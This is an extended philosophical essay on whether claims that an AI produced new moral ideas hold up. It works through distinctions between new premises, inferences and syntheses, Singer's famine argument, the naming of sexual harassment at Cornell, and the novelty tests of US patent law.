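# Novelty and Recombination in Claims That an AI Produced New Moral Ideas

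## What it means for a moral idea to be new

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* caused a stir with an article written mostly by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic (Linacre, *Philosophically speaking*, 2026). Episodes like this raise the question of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) can produce a new moral idea. Philosophers have begun trying to test and measure how well AI systems can do philosophical research (Weinberg, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, 2026).

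A common complaint is that AI only repeats old ideas in new wording. Behind it is the view, described in AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, that language models mainly reproduce and adapt existing text. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), answers that hardly any human philosopher can honestly claim a wholly new idea either, since much of their work is interpretation, analysis and survey.

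The complaint and the answer could both be right, because "new" can apply to a starting point, a step of reasoning or a combination, and also depends on what the idea is compared with. Knowing how language models are trained helps in judging whether their ideas are new. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, its training data. After each prediction, the developer's software adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers.

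### Premise, inference and synthesis

Suppose that a small town keeps a complete record of everything its people have said or written about right and wrong. A short argument concerns a historian in the town archive:

1. The rule: it is wrong to read anyone's private letters without the writer's consent.
2. The fact: the historian is reading the letters of a woman who died without consenting to it.
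3. The verdict: the historian is doing wrong.

A moral idea can be new as an inference, meaning a conclusion nobody had drawn from premises people already held. For example, everyone in a town might accept a moral rule and know a fact it applies to, but never connect the two because they think of the rule only when they handle a neighbor's mail. A newcomer who connects them and announces the verdict has made a new inference.

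In a different version of the record, the rule appears in the priest's sermons, the fact in the archive's register, and the verdict in a complaint from the woman's grandchildren, who gave no reason for it. No person or document has all three. A newcomer who joins them into one reasoned position has made a new synthesis, a position assembled from parts that different people or texts held separately. All of her claims, including her conclusion, were already in the record.

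In another version of the record, the townspeople already know the fact and accept the verdict, but only because the letters belong to the grandchildren, who never lent them. The town's only relevant rules concern property, and nobody there has thought of reading as a wrong in itself. If someone now proposes that reading a writer's letters without her consent wrongs her, whoever owns the paper, that rule is a new premise, meaning a basic moral claim or concept that does not follow from claims already held.

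Real cases are seldom this clear-cut, because a new premise usually leads to new conclusions, and a synthesis often supports an inference that neither source could support alone.

Recombination means making something new by rearranging existing elements. It includes every synthesis (the creativity theorist Margaret Boden calls the joining of familiar ideas "combinational creativity"). It also includes many inferences, but some require something that isn't in the premises. For example, a proof in geometry may need a line that isn't in the original figure. Even if the charge that a model "only recombines" is true, the model may still have reached a conclusion that nobody had drawn before.

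### New compared with what

Anyone who calls an idea new has to name the baseline, the body of ideas it is compared with. For a language model, the most important baselines are the prompt (the text a user gives the model), the training data, and the public record (everything anyone has ever made public). These overlap but are not identical. A prompt can contain unpublished notes, and training data leave out books that nobody has digitized and anything that appeared after the developer collected the data.

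John Q (the economist John Quiggin) gives an example from the theory of evidence in *Ravens and robots* (2026). The philosopher Carl Hempel observed that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "every non-black thing is not a raven", so seeing a white shoe should count as slight evidence that all ravens are black. John Q thought of a reply. In a world with one raven and one shoe, where each may or may not be black and their colors are independent, an observer who sees the shoe learns nothing about the raven. He put this to Deep Research, a research tool from OpenAI, and found that I. J. Good had put forward a more complicated version in the 1960s. The argument was therefore already in the public record, though it may have been new to John Q.

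The notebooks of the logician Kurt Gödel are an opposite case. According to UA.News' *ШІ допоміг виявити в нотатках Ґеделя сотні невідомих теорем*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Guardian, the Finnish logician Jan von Plato gave Claude his transcriptions of notebooks from the early 1940s, along with six of his own books on Gödel. Claude picked out 663 theorems for which Gödel had a proof, a sketch of one or an idea for one. Hundreds of these theorems were new relative to the public record, but they were not new relative to the prompt, which contained Gödel's notes on them, though not always a finished proof.

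### Three readings of "beyond the training data"

People who credit an AI with a new idea often say that the AI went beyond its training data. The weakest reading is that the data do not state the idea. A stronger reading is that the idea cannot be derived from the data. The strongest is that the data do not support the idea, even inconclusively.

Researchers can measure the weakest reading when the training data are public. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared the output of two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, with the whole of the text that had gone into their initial training. They define the novelty of an output *y* as

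$$\min_{d \in C}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

where *C* is the training data, *d* is a document in it, and φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing, so the formula finds the nearest document and gives its distance from the output. Many earlier measures counted shared strings of words. A thorough paraphrase shares hardly any long strings with its original, and so it passed for new.

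The newer measure showed that the models drew on their training data over longer passages than earlier work had reported. But when SmolLM continued a human-written passage, its continuation was about as far from the training data as new human text was.

A large distance from the data proves little on its own. Davydov and colleagues point out that a nonsensical output counts as novel simply because nothing like it is in the data. In part of their study, they therefore kept only correct answers, which is possible with mathematics problems because they come with an answer key that moral questions lack. Distance is also a poor guide to whether an idea can be derived from existing ones. In the town where everybody accepts the rule and the fact, the verdict may be some distance from both and still follow from them in one step. That verdict is beyond the town's record only on the weakest reading.

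The record can support more moral ideas than can be derived from it. Suppose it contains judgments that a husband was wrong to open his wife's letters and that an innkeeper was wrong to open a guest's, but no general rule about letters. These judgments support a rule against opening other people's letters, but the rule does not follow from them, since a third case might differ.

If a language model's training data did not support a moral idea at all, the support would have to come from somewhere else, and it is hard to say where. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and notes that current models already produce the judgment that pointless intense pain is bad. If models get their intuitions this way, those intuitions reflect the training data and add little independent evidence.

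### Why "derivable" needs care

Human moral writing contradicts itself. It includes defenses and condemnations of slavery, and it includes speeches that novelists wrote for their villains. This is awkward because in classical logic, the standard system, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the town's record contains both "the historian is doing wrong" and "the historian is not doing wrong", and take any unrelated claim, such as "left-handed people ought to pay a special tax". The derivation is short:

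1. The historian is doing wrong. (From the record.)
2. Either the historian is doing wrong or left-handed people ought to pay a special tax. (From line 1, since an either-or sentence is true if one side of it is.)
3. The historian is not doing wrong. (From the record.)
4. Left-handed people ought to pay a special tax. (From lines 2 and 3, since line 3 rules out one side.)

The same steps lead to every other moral claim and to its denial. If "derivable" meant derivable from all the data, every moral claim would be derivable, and the second reading of "beyond the training data" would be useless. Some logicians change the logic to block such derivations, but restricting the premises is simpler. A claim then counts as derivable only if it follows from a consistent part of the data, meaning sentences that could all be true together.

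The drawback of this repair is that two parts can each be consistent and still support contradictory conclusions. The rule and the fact are consistent with each other and imply the verdict, but a line in the historian's memoirs, which is also consistent on its own, implies that the verdict is false. So anyone who says that a moral claim was derivable has to say from which part, and that part should be one that somebody could plausibly hold as a view. A large model's training data are so varied that someone free to pick sentences from unrelated texts could probably assemble a consistent set that implies almost any conclusion.

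### Redescribing a premise as an inference

The division into premise, inference and synthesis also has a difficulty. In the earlier example of the town that had only rules of property, the rule about letters was a new premise, but a skeptic may say it was an inference. Everybody in the town knew that people write private letters for a chosen reader. Adding the conditional "if people write private letters for a chosen reader, then it is wrong to read them without the writer's consent" makes the rule follow from what the town already believed.

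The move works for any premise whatever. Let N be the new claim and F something that people already believed. N follows from F together with "if F then N". But anyone who believes F and accepts the conditional is committed to exactly what a believer in both F and N is committed to:

F and (if F then N) = F and N

The newness is now in the conditional. One can also reverse the description and say that the newcomer who first drew the verdict discovered the premise "if the rule and the fact hold, the historian is doing wrong". A synthesis becomes a premise if one adds the claim that the priest's rule applies to the archive's register.

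The remedy is to write out the smallest reconstruction of the argument under each description and compare the results. A smallest reconstruction is a set of premises, not including the conclusion, that together imply the conclusion but would no longer do so if any premise were removed. One then checks whether each premise appears in the baseline.

| Town and description | Premises that yield the verdict | Missing from the record |
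|---|---|---|
| Everybody accepts the rule and the fact; verdict described as an inference | The rule, the fact | Nothing |
| Same town; verdict described as resting on a new conditional | The rule, the fact (the conditional is superfluous) | Nothing |
| Only property rules; the rule described as a premise | The rule, the fact | The rule |
| Only property rules; the rule described as an inference | People write letters for a chosen reader, the added conditional, the fact | The added conditional |
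| Rule, fact and verdict in separate documents | The rule, the fact | Nothing, though no document has both |

In the town with only property rules, one moral claim is missing under either description, so the newcomer supplied a new premise. Where everybody accepts the rule and the fact, nothing is missing, because the conditional that joins them to the verdict is true by logic alone and doesn't count as a missing claim. The last column therefore shows no missing claim for either an inference or a synthesis. They can be told apart by checking whether anyone had held the premises together and whether the conclusion was already on record.

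Whether a moral idea is new still depends a lot on how one states what people leave unsaid. The townspeople's rule was about "anyone", but they may have meant only the living. If so, the verdict also needs the premise that one can wrong the dead, and a commentator who adds it without saying so makes a substantial moral claim while appearing only to clarify the rule. The Gödel notebooks presented a similar problem in mathematics. UA.News reports that about 200 of the 663 theorems needed more exact wording or additional assumptions. The logician Joel David Hamkins said of one reconstructed proof that historians have yet to work out how much of it is Gödel's and how much is the AI's.

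### What moral knowledge would require besides newness

On the usual philosophical account, knowledge is a belief that is true, justified, and not reached by luck. Whether a language model believes anything is a separate dispute, but the other conditions apply to whatever it writes, and a claim can be new without meeting any of them. For example, Coq, a program that checks proofs, verified about 400 theorems from Gödel's unpublished notebooks as stated, but about 50 others were false. No existing program can check moral claims in this way.

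Philosophers disagree about what it means for a moral claim to be right. Moral realists hold that a moral claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, so the entire written record could be mistaken, and a claim that no text supports could still be true. Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on what people would accept or value under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and having thought the matter through. Many constructivists prefer to speak of correctness rather than truth. On their view, a correct new idea must have some connection with attitudes that people have or would come to have. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI would have an easier task if moral truth depended on attitudes in this way, because one can check what people would care about under given conditions.

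Part of the justification for a claim can come from the reader's trust in the author's judgment. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doubts that even experts have a good sense of everything that shapes their choice of words, and adds that a slightly different phrasing sends a different signal. If he is right, someone who merely approves a model's text may not notice how it differs from what they would have written, so readers have less reason to take it as a record of that person's judgment. Readers can often do without this trust when the text contains an inference, because they can check the steps themselves. Since a basic premise has no such steps, they can only ask whether it seems right on reflection and fits with the rest of what they have reason to believe. Fit is limited evidence, because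 reasoning may only make a set of beliefs coherent, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, without correcting a wrong starting point.

The condition about luck matters especially for language models, which usually choose words partly at random. If a model prints a thousand moral principles and one is correct, nobody knows that principle from the printout alone. Ruling out luck would take a method that does not easily go wrong. Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman to build several AI systems that reason in different ways, find out which do best in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those systems the moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that what works in such fields may fail in ethics, where reaching the right view may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and also suggests trusting answers on which very different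 methods agree. Such agreement would be weaker evidence if all the systems had trained on much the same human writing, because they could have inherited the same mistake.

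## Two human cases: Singer's famine argument and the naming of sexual harassment

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries act wrongly if they spend money on luxuries while others starve. In 1975, a group of women at Cornell University began using the term "sexual harassment". Singer seems to have drawn a new inference from premises that people already accepted, while the women at Cornell seem to have introduced a new moral concept. Both descriptions can be disputed, even though the people involved left a record of what they were doing.

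### Singer's argument

Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. By the estimate he used, it would cost £464 million to keep them alive for a year, and donors had given about £65 million. Britain's contribution was £14.75 million. Its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million. In numbered form, Singer's argument is:

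1. It is bad for people to suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without a sacrifice of that kind.
4. Therefore, people in rich countries ought to give to famine relief.

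Singer doesn't argue for premise 1, and tells anyone who rejects it to stop reading. In premise 2, a sacrifice of comparable moral importance means causing something else that is just as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about a good of similar weight. In his example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes matter little compared with a child's death.

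Singer warns that Premise 2 is less mild than it sounds. It makes no exception for distance, so a stranger in Bengal has the same claim on a donor as a neighbor's child. Singer defends this by appealing to impartiality, and adds that relief workers can now direct aid almost as well as a donor could help someone on the same block. Premise 2 also makes no exception for cases in which many other people could help. If several people stood around the pond doing nothing, each would still be obliged to rescue the child.

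Some donors may reason that £5 from everybody would be enough, so nobody owes more than £5. Singer replies that this shows only what a donor would owe if everybody gave £5, and not everybody will.

If the argument is sound, giving to famine relief is a duty and not charity, and it is wrong to buy new clothes just to look well dressed. Singer thinks people should keep giving until a further gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. He also offers a moderate version of premise 2, which requires people to prevent something very bad when they can without sacrificing anything morally significant. He says that if people followed even this version, it would slow the consumer society and perhaps end it.

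Most philosophers who discuss the argument think it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Luczak (2025) disagrees in *Rethinking Singer*, arguing that the premises imply at most that people ought to prevent the suffering, which they could do by volunteering, giving blood or campaigning for better policies. A defender of Singer could answer that premise 2 still applies if people have done all this and preventable deaths remain. But that answer needs the further premise that people will exhaust these alternatives before the need is met. Luczak accepts a version from Singer's later book *Practical Ethics*, with the added premise that extreme poverty exists, but that version concludes only that people ought to prevent some of that poverty.

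### Did readers already accept the principle?

Singer's argument is a new inference only for readers who already held its premises, and most of his critics reject premise 2. Timmerman explains in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015) that Singer meant the pond to remind readers of something they already believed. Few of them can have formulated this belief as a general principle; they had judgments about particular cases. The judgment that one must save the child supports premise 2 if premise 2 best explains it, but a narrower principle, such as a duty to make sacrifices in rare emergencies, might explain it equally well.

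Timmerman tests this with a story about a woman called Lisa. Hackers take $200 from her bank account every five minutes until she arrives at the bank. On her way there, she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child in it, and each rescue takes about five minutes. Once she enters the bank, the children still in the water drown. This happens every day for the rest of her life.

Under premise 2, Lisa must keep rescuing children until all she has left are things that matter nearly as much as a child's life, such as a healthy diet and somewhere to live. Timmerman thinks it is common sense that she may stop before that point at least once in the next 80 years, perhaps to go to the theater. If so, premise 2 is false. People can believe this about Lisa and still insist on saving the child in Singer's pond, because they imagine that rescue as a single event.

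Timmerman concedes that the story won't persuade someone who already thinks that people should always do whatever has the best results for everyone. It works better as evidence of what other readers believed, because it relies on the same kind of intuition as Singer's pond case. Anyone who trusts the reaction to one case but dismisses the reaction to the other has to explain why.

Readers' behavior is weaker evidence, because people often fail to do what they sincerely think is right. A review of one of Singer's later books in The New York Review of Books estimates that premise 2 would require a household with the median income of the magazine's subscribers, $123,600 a year, to give away more than half of it. The reviewer asks whether anyone, including Singer, really believes the principle.

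Whether Singer supplied a new premise therefore depends on the reader. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, already had a theory that leads to premise 2, so they could infer a duty to donate. Others may have met a similar duty in older writers such as Thomas Aquinas, whom Singer quotes on what the rich owe the poor. But for readers whose beliefs covered only the pond and similar cases, premise 2 was new, though those beliefs partly supported it.

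The moderate version is closer to what most people think, but what it requires depends on what they consider morally significant. In a postscript replying to the philosopher John Arthur, Singer admits that someone could think it morally significant to be fashionably dressed without being obviously irrational. But he says most people would admit to spending a good deal on things that are morally insignificant by their own standards. For them, the moderate argument's less startling conclusion, that they should give away the money they themselves think they spend on trifles, follows from what they already accept.

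### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

If an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. A critic who believes it is not wrong to keep most of one's income, but agrees that famine is bad and that gifts relieve it, can therefore infer that premise 2 is false. Philosophy Now's *Peter Singer Says You Are a Bad Person* treats rejecting a premise as one legitimate response to an unwelcome conclusion.

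Timmerman asks critics to say which premise is false and why, rather than rely on a feeling that the conclusion is absurd. Singer replies that people's usual judgments about such matters don't show that he is wrong. Drawing on the philosopher J. O. Urmson, he suggests that people judge as they do because a society needs rules against killing and stealing to survive, but can get by without helping outsiders. If that is why people think famine relief is optional, they would probably think so whether or not it was true. But a similar explanation may apply to people's judgment about the pond, because a society also does better when neighbors rescue each other's children.

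Probabilities make the choice clearer. Call the probability that a claim is false the doubt about it. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion *C* can't be greater than the doubts about the premises added together:

$$1-P(C)\;\le\;(1-P(p_1))+(1-P(p_2))+(1-P(p_3))$$

If a reader gives each of Singer's three premises a probability of 0.95, the doubts add up to 0.15, so the conclusion should get at least 0.85. Suppose the same reader would have given the conclusion 0.10 before reading the essay. The reader can restore consistency by raising the conclusion to 0.85, or by leaving it at 0.10 and lowering premise 2 to 0.20 or less. Many positions in between are also consistent.

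So readers can come to know a conclusion by inference only if they have better grounds for accepting the premises than for denying the conclusion, and the argument itself can't provide those grounds. Singer did show that several common beliefs could not all be true. Even readers who gave up premise 2 learned something, because it had looked obvious to them.

The New York Review of Books finds another response in Singer's own later writings. Someone can agree that morality requires the gifts but deny that people always have most reason to do what it requires.

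### Does deduction yield new knowledge?

An older objection is that nobody learns anything from an argument, even a valid one, if they already know its premises. John Stuart Mill discussed it in *A System of Logic* (the chapter is reproduced by The Logic Museum). His example was a syllogism, a deduction from two premises, about the Duke of Wellington, who was then alive: all men are mortal, the Duke is a man, therefore the Duke is mortal. Mill argued that nobody can be certain that all men are mortal while doubting that one of them is, so the general premise assumes what the syllogism is supposed to prove. By the same reasoning, anyone who doubted that there was a duty to give to famine relief could not justifiably assert premise 2.

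Mill answered that the evidence that the Duke will die is the deaths of John, Thomas and everybody else in the past. People infer from those cases that all men are mortal, and the general statement is a note of that inference. Applying it to the Duke, Mill says, is "merely deciphering our own notes". People can also skip the general statement and reason straight from old cases to a new one, as a child who has burned a finger avoids the next flame. If Mill is right, the real inference in Singer's essay goes from the pond to Bengal, and it is only as good as the likeness between them. Timmerman challenges that likeness with the story about Lisa.

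Edward Buckner, in a commentary for The Logic Museum, rejects Mill's objection altogether. In his example, an examiner who has marked a pile of anonymous papers can be certain that every candidate passed and still not know that Susan was a candidate. On learning that she was, the examiner can combine this new fact with the general claim and conclude that Susan passed. This reply doesn't help with Singer's readers, because Singer says that nobody could claim to be unaware of the famine. Readers who also held premise 2 had everything they needed to draw the conclusion and still had not drawn it.

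The logicians Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel called this kind of difficulty the paradox of inference. As Duží (2010), in *The Paradox of Inference and the Non-Triviality of Analytic Information*, states it, the premises of a valid argument already contain the conclusion, so the conclusion appears to offer nothing new. A theory of information that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap formulated in 1952 gives the paradox an exact form. On their theory, the more possibilities a claim excludes, the more information it carries. Let *p* be "this gift would save a life at no comparable cost" and *q* be "the donor ought to make this gift". There are four possibilities:

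| Possibility | Does *p* exclude it? | Does "if *p* then *q*" exclude it? | Does *q* exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* true, *q* true | No | No | No |
| *p* true, *q* false | No | Yes | Yes |
| *p* false, *q* true | Yes | No | No |
| *p* false, *q* false | Yes | No | Yes |

The premises *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together exclude every possibility that *q* excludes, so by this measure *q* adds no information.

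The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka tried to measure what such a theory leaves out. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, he notes that a proposition doesn't always show directly which possibilities it excludes, so some look open until someone reasons them away. His measure of surface information still counts these possibilities as open, while his measure of depth information does not. A sudoku puzzle roughly illustrates the difference. The printed numbers permit only one solution, so the finished grid adds no depth information. But to someone just starting the puzzle, most of the squares look open, and each deduction closes some of them. Deduction can therefore increase surface information, but never depth information.

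D'Agostino and Larese (2023) explain that Hintikka had in mind arguments about relations, such as one person owing something to another, in which the reasoner has to introduce new individuals to reach the conclusion. A geometer who draws an extra line does something similar. Neither the syllogism about the Duke nor the argument in the table requires such a step, so Hintikka's distinction doesn't explain what anyone could learn from them. D'Agostino and Larese also find conceptual and technical difficulties in his work. They propose a family of logics that limit how deeply a reasoner can go, which build on a system for arguments that use only words such as "and", "or" and "if".

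Such limits are used because real reasoners have limited time and attention. *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents* (2013) quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of probability, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. The person doesn't know the digit, although it follows from mathematics they already accept.

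People also often miss consequences of their moral beliefs, usually because they have not put two thoughts together and less often because the calculation is long. Singer remarks that it doesn't occur to people buying new clothes that they could give the money to famine relief instead. A new inference gives a reasoner who misses such consequences a conclusion to act on, though it can't make that conclusion more certain than the premises allow. The inference can also be the first real test of a premise, because people commonly accept a principle before they know what it implies.

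### The naming of sexual harassment

Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, was an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell. According to Time, she resigned because her supervisor kept touching her and the university had refused to transfer her. Alexander Street's *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* recounts that she was physically ill by then. When she applied for unemployment benefits, the claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years. Wood was "at a loss" to describe what had happened, according to the writer Susan Brownmiller, quoted in BroadAgenda. Her claim was denied on the ground that she had quit for "personal reasons".

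Lin Farley was teaching a class at Cornell on women and work. The Day's *Who coined the term 'sexual harassment'?* quotes her recollection that all her students had already lost a job, or felt forced to leave one, after refusing a boss's sexual advances. Farley and her colleagues Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné organized a meeting with Wood and others and looked for a name for the problem. Blakemore reports that they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". Farley later said they had all needed to be talking about the same thing.

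On April 3, 1975, the three women issued a press release, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, which contains one of the earliest printed uses of "sexual harassment", although its title uses the older word "exploitation". It announced a new group, Working Women United, and a public meeting on May 4 where women would describe what had happened to them at work. The meeting drew 275 women, and the speakers included secretaries, factory workers, waitresses and filmmakers. In a survey that Meyer and Sauvigné commissioned, more than 75 percent of respondents had been harassed. The exact date of the coinage is less certain, but Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment* traces it to discussions that Farley held at Cornell in 1974.

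The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's case a central example in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Fricker argues that gaps in a society's shared concepts can put some people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experience. She calls this hermeneutical injustice. On her account, neither Wood nor the professor had the concept of sexual harassment, but only Wood urgently needed it. In Fürst's summary, Wood had trouble making her experience intelligible to herself and to others, and she could not understand it until somebody filled the gap.

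It is hard to tell how much Wood failed to understand. She had asked for a transfer, so she knew she needed to get away from something. Farley's students could say in ordinary words what their bosses had done. Wood may have been at a loss because she was embarrassed, or because no reason the investigator would accept seemed to fit. If so, the gap was mainly in the concepts officials recognized, and less in Wood's understanding. Fricker's account can allow for that, because people are still at a disadvantage when others cannot interpret their experience.

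### A new premise, a new concept or a synthesis

One reconstruction of the women's case needs only a moral premise that campaigners had already made familiar:

1. It is wrong to deny a woman an equal chance to work because she is a woman.
2. A boss who drives a woman out of her job with unwanted sexual advances denies her an equal chance to work because she is a woman.
3. Therefore, the boss acts wrongly.

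On this reading, the new concept made it easier to see that an old premise applied. But someone in 1975 could have rejected step 2 by saying that the boss was pursuing a particular woman he found attractive and that this was a private matter. To answer, the women had to show that such cases formed a pattern.

A woman who knew only about her own job could blame the harassment on one man's character or on something she had done. When Farley's students at Cornell compared their experiences, those explanations became less plausible. This supports describing the idea of sexual harassment as a synthesis, because different women held separate parts of it. According to Alexander Street, the organized movement against sexual harassment also combined liberal feminists' opposition to job discrimination with radical feminists' opposition to violence against women.

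The testimony alone did not settle the moral question, because people can know that something is very common and conclude that it is a normal part of working life.

Naming sexual harassment arguably added a new premise, because "harassment" is a word of condemnation. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Someone who had seen the boss's behavior as flirting and then agreed to call it harassment had also accepted a moral judgment.

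A new word can be distinguished from a new premise by the conclusions it adds. A definition that only abbreviates a longer phrase adds no conclusions except ones that contain the new word, because anyone can put the phrase back and whatever followed before still follows. Such a definition can still be useful in the way that surface information is, because it makes a conclusion easier to reach. If moral claims stated in the old vocabulary follow only once the new term is introduced, a premise must have been added with it.

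Farley's definition, from her 1978 book *Sexual Shakedown*, fits this test well. It covers unsolicited, unreciprocated behavior by men that puts a woman's role as a woman above her function as a worker, but it doesn't say that such behavior is wrong. The old premise about equal chances implies that a boss acts wrongly if he fires a woman for refusing him. It is less clear that the premise already implied the same about an unwelcome remark by a coworker with no power over her job. Most plausibly, the women synthesized their testimony into a concept, which brought the clearest cases under an existing premise, while the milder cases needed a further moral claim.

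### Moody-Adams on existing concepts

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams would not call even that further claim fundamentally new. *The Idea of Moral Progress* (Moody-Adams, 1999) argues that people's moral beliefs improve when they deepen their grasp of moral concepts they already have, and that their practices improve when their actions and institutions reflect this deeper understanding. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) calls the improvement in belief "semantic deepening" and adds that Moody-Adams thinks all moral progress is local. On this view, one can say that a society has become freer, relative to a particular conception of freedom, but not that the world has become better in every respect.

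Her argument against fundamentally new moral concepts is based on how moral ideas spread. For an insight to change a society, many people have to understand it and connect it with what they already care about. They could not connect a totally new concept with anything, so they could not absorb it or pass it on. She infers that past societies' moral failures were not caused by a lack of the right ideas. In her view, people often avoided knowing what they could have known. In Cornell's case, this would mean that the university and the claims office already had concepts of justice and equality that covered Wood's complaint, but did not want to see how widely those concepts applied.

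Her argument seems to rule out a moral concept with no connection to any earlier one, but a concept can be new and still be connected to earlier ones. Farley's definition uses only familiar words, so people could learn it quickly, yet nobody had picked out that set of acts as one kind of wrong by thinking harder about the word "equality". If the women first identified harassment and only then concluded that equality at work requires protection from it, the new concept caused their deeper understanding of equality, and calling the whole process "deepening" would leave out the step that made it possible.

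Wood's difficulty describing her experience raises another problem for Moody-Adams. An official or a professor may have had a motive for not knowing, but Wood had every reason to find the right description. A defender of Moody-Adams could answer that Wood understood well enough and that other people's evasions left her without words they would accept. Her request for a transfer gives that answer some support, but it is harder to defend for all the women who spoke up only after comparing their experiences.

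*The dynamics of moral progress* gives a different reply to Moody-Adams, using the abolition of slavery as its example. It argues that changes in belief and changes in institutions are intertwined, and that progress comes mainly from changes in the social and economic conditions under which people make moral judgments. The Cornell case fits this well. The students in Farley's class compared experiences because they had all gone out to work and had a class in which to talk about it.

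The Cornell case leaves open whether anyone discovered a moral fact. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* discusses Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation*, which gives sexual harassment, genocide, racism and hate speech as examples of recently developed concepts. The Introduction raises the question of whether the moral facts that such concepts track exist before the concepts do. If they do, the supervisor was already wronging Wood before anyone had a name for it, and the women found a better way to express a truth. If the concept helped create the fact, it is hard to explain why Wood was right to object at the time. Her case gives some support to the view that the wrong existed before the concept.

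### Argument, experience and testimony as sources of premises

Argument alone could not have produced Singer's principle as a basic premise, because the conclusion of a deduction follows from other premises. He supported the principle with a judgment about a drowning child, which he did not derive from anything. But people can learn from argument that they need a new premise. Someone who thinks Lisa may go to the theater but the passer-by must save the child in the pond has given up premise 2 and still needs a principle that covers both cases.

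Most of Singer's readers had probably never saved a drowning child, but they could judge the case by imagining it. They depended on other people's reports only for the facts about Bengal. The women at Cornell used testimony to understand their own experiences. Each already knew what had happened to her and how it had affected her, which gave her reason to think that something was wrong, but she needed to hear from the others before she could see it as a wrong done to women at work.

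A language model is trained mostly on testimony and could compare far more accounts than a class at Cornell could, provided that people had written them down. Before 1975, the lack of a concept of sexual harassment made such accounts harder to write and harder to recognize as describing the same thing. Wood's resignation was recorded as being for "personal reasons", and a program trained on the claims office's files could not have learned from that phrase what her supervisor had done.

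## Patent law's tests: the gas pedal in KSR v. Teleflex

Patent examiners have to decide whether an invention is new and whether it differs enough from what people already had. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time, so a patent on something old would take away what the public already has. The rules US examiners and courts use to prevent this can also help examine claims that a moral argument is new.

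The U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Company of Kansas City* (1966) sets out three conditions for a patent. The invention must be useful. It must be novel under section 102 of the patent statute, meaning nobody had already made it public. It must also be non-obvious under section 103, meaning a person of ordinary skill in the field would not have found the step from earlier work obvious.

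Until 1952 the patent statute required only that an invention be new and useful, but the courts had long demanded more. In an 1851 case, the Supreme Court ruled against an inventor who had made doorknobs from clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because the change took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic had. When Congress wrote this requirement into section 103, it added that the way someone made an invention could not count against it. The Court believed that Congress wanted to do away with a phrase from a 1941 opinion, "flash of creative genius". An inventor can therefore get a patent as easily through years of trial and error as through a sudden insight. US courts do insist that the inventor be human, but the tests of novelty and non-obviousness apply to the invention and not to the inventor's thinking, which makes them convenient for judging a language model's output.

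### Novelty: one source, every element

Prior art is whatever was available to the public before the inventor applied for the patent. It includes earlier patents, printed publications, public use and sales anywhere in the world, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual (*Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)*, 2013). An inventor's own disclosure in the year before the application usually doesn't count.

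If a single earlier source already contains the whole invention, lawyers say that it anticipates the invention, and the claim to novelty fails. An examiner can check this in four steps:

1. Divide the claim into its elements. (A claim is a numbered sentence in the patent that states exactly what the inventor wants to own.)
2. Take one earlier source and look for every element in it.
3. Check that the source arranges the elements in the same way as the claim.
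4. Check that a person of ordinary skill could make the invention from the source without undue experimentation.

The third step decided a case about a patent on Internet payments. The trial court had found all the elements in one document, but Crowell & Moring's *Lacking Disclosure Of An Algorithm For Performing The Recited Computer Function* explains that they came from two separate examples. The Federal Circuit (2008), the appeals court for patent cases, held that this was not enough, because a document anticipates a claim only if it also combines the elements as the claim does.

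By this standard, to show that a model's moral argument was anticipated, a critic has to find one document that makes the whole argument. Saying "it was all in the training data" isn't enough, because training data consist of an enormous number of documents. If the premises come from a sermon, a novel and a court report, the argument is novel in the patent lawyer's sense, though the critic can still say that combining them was obvious.

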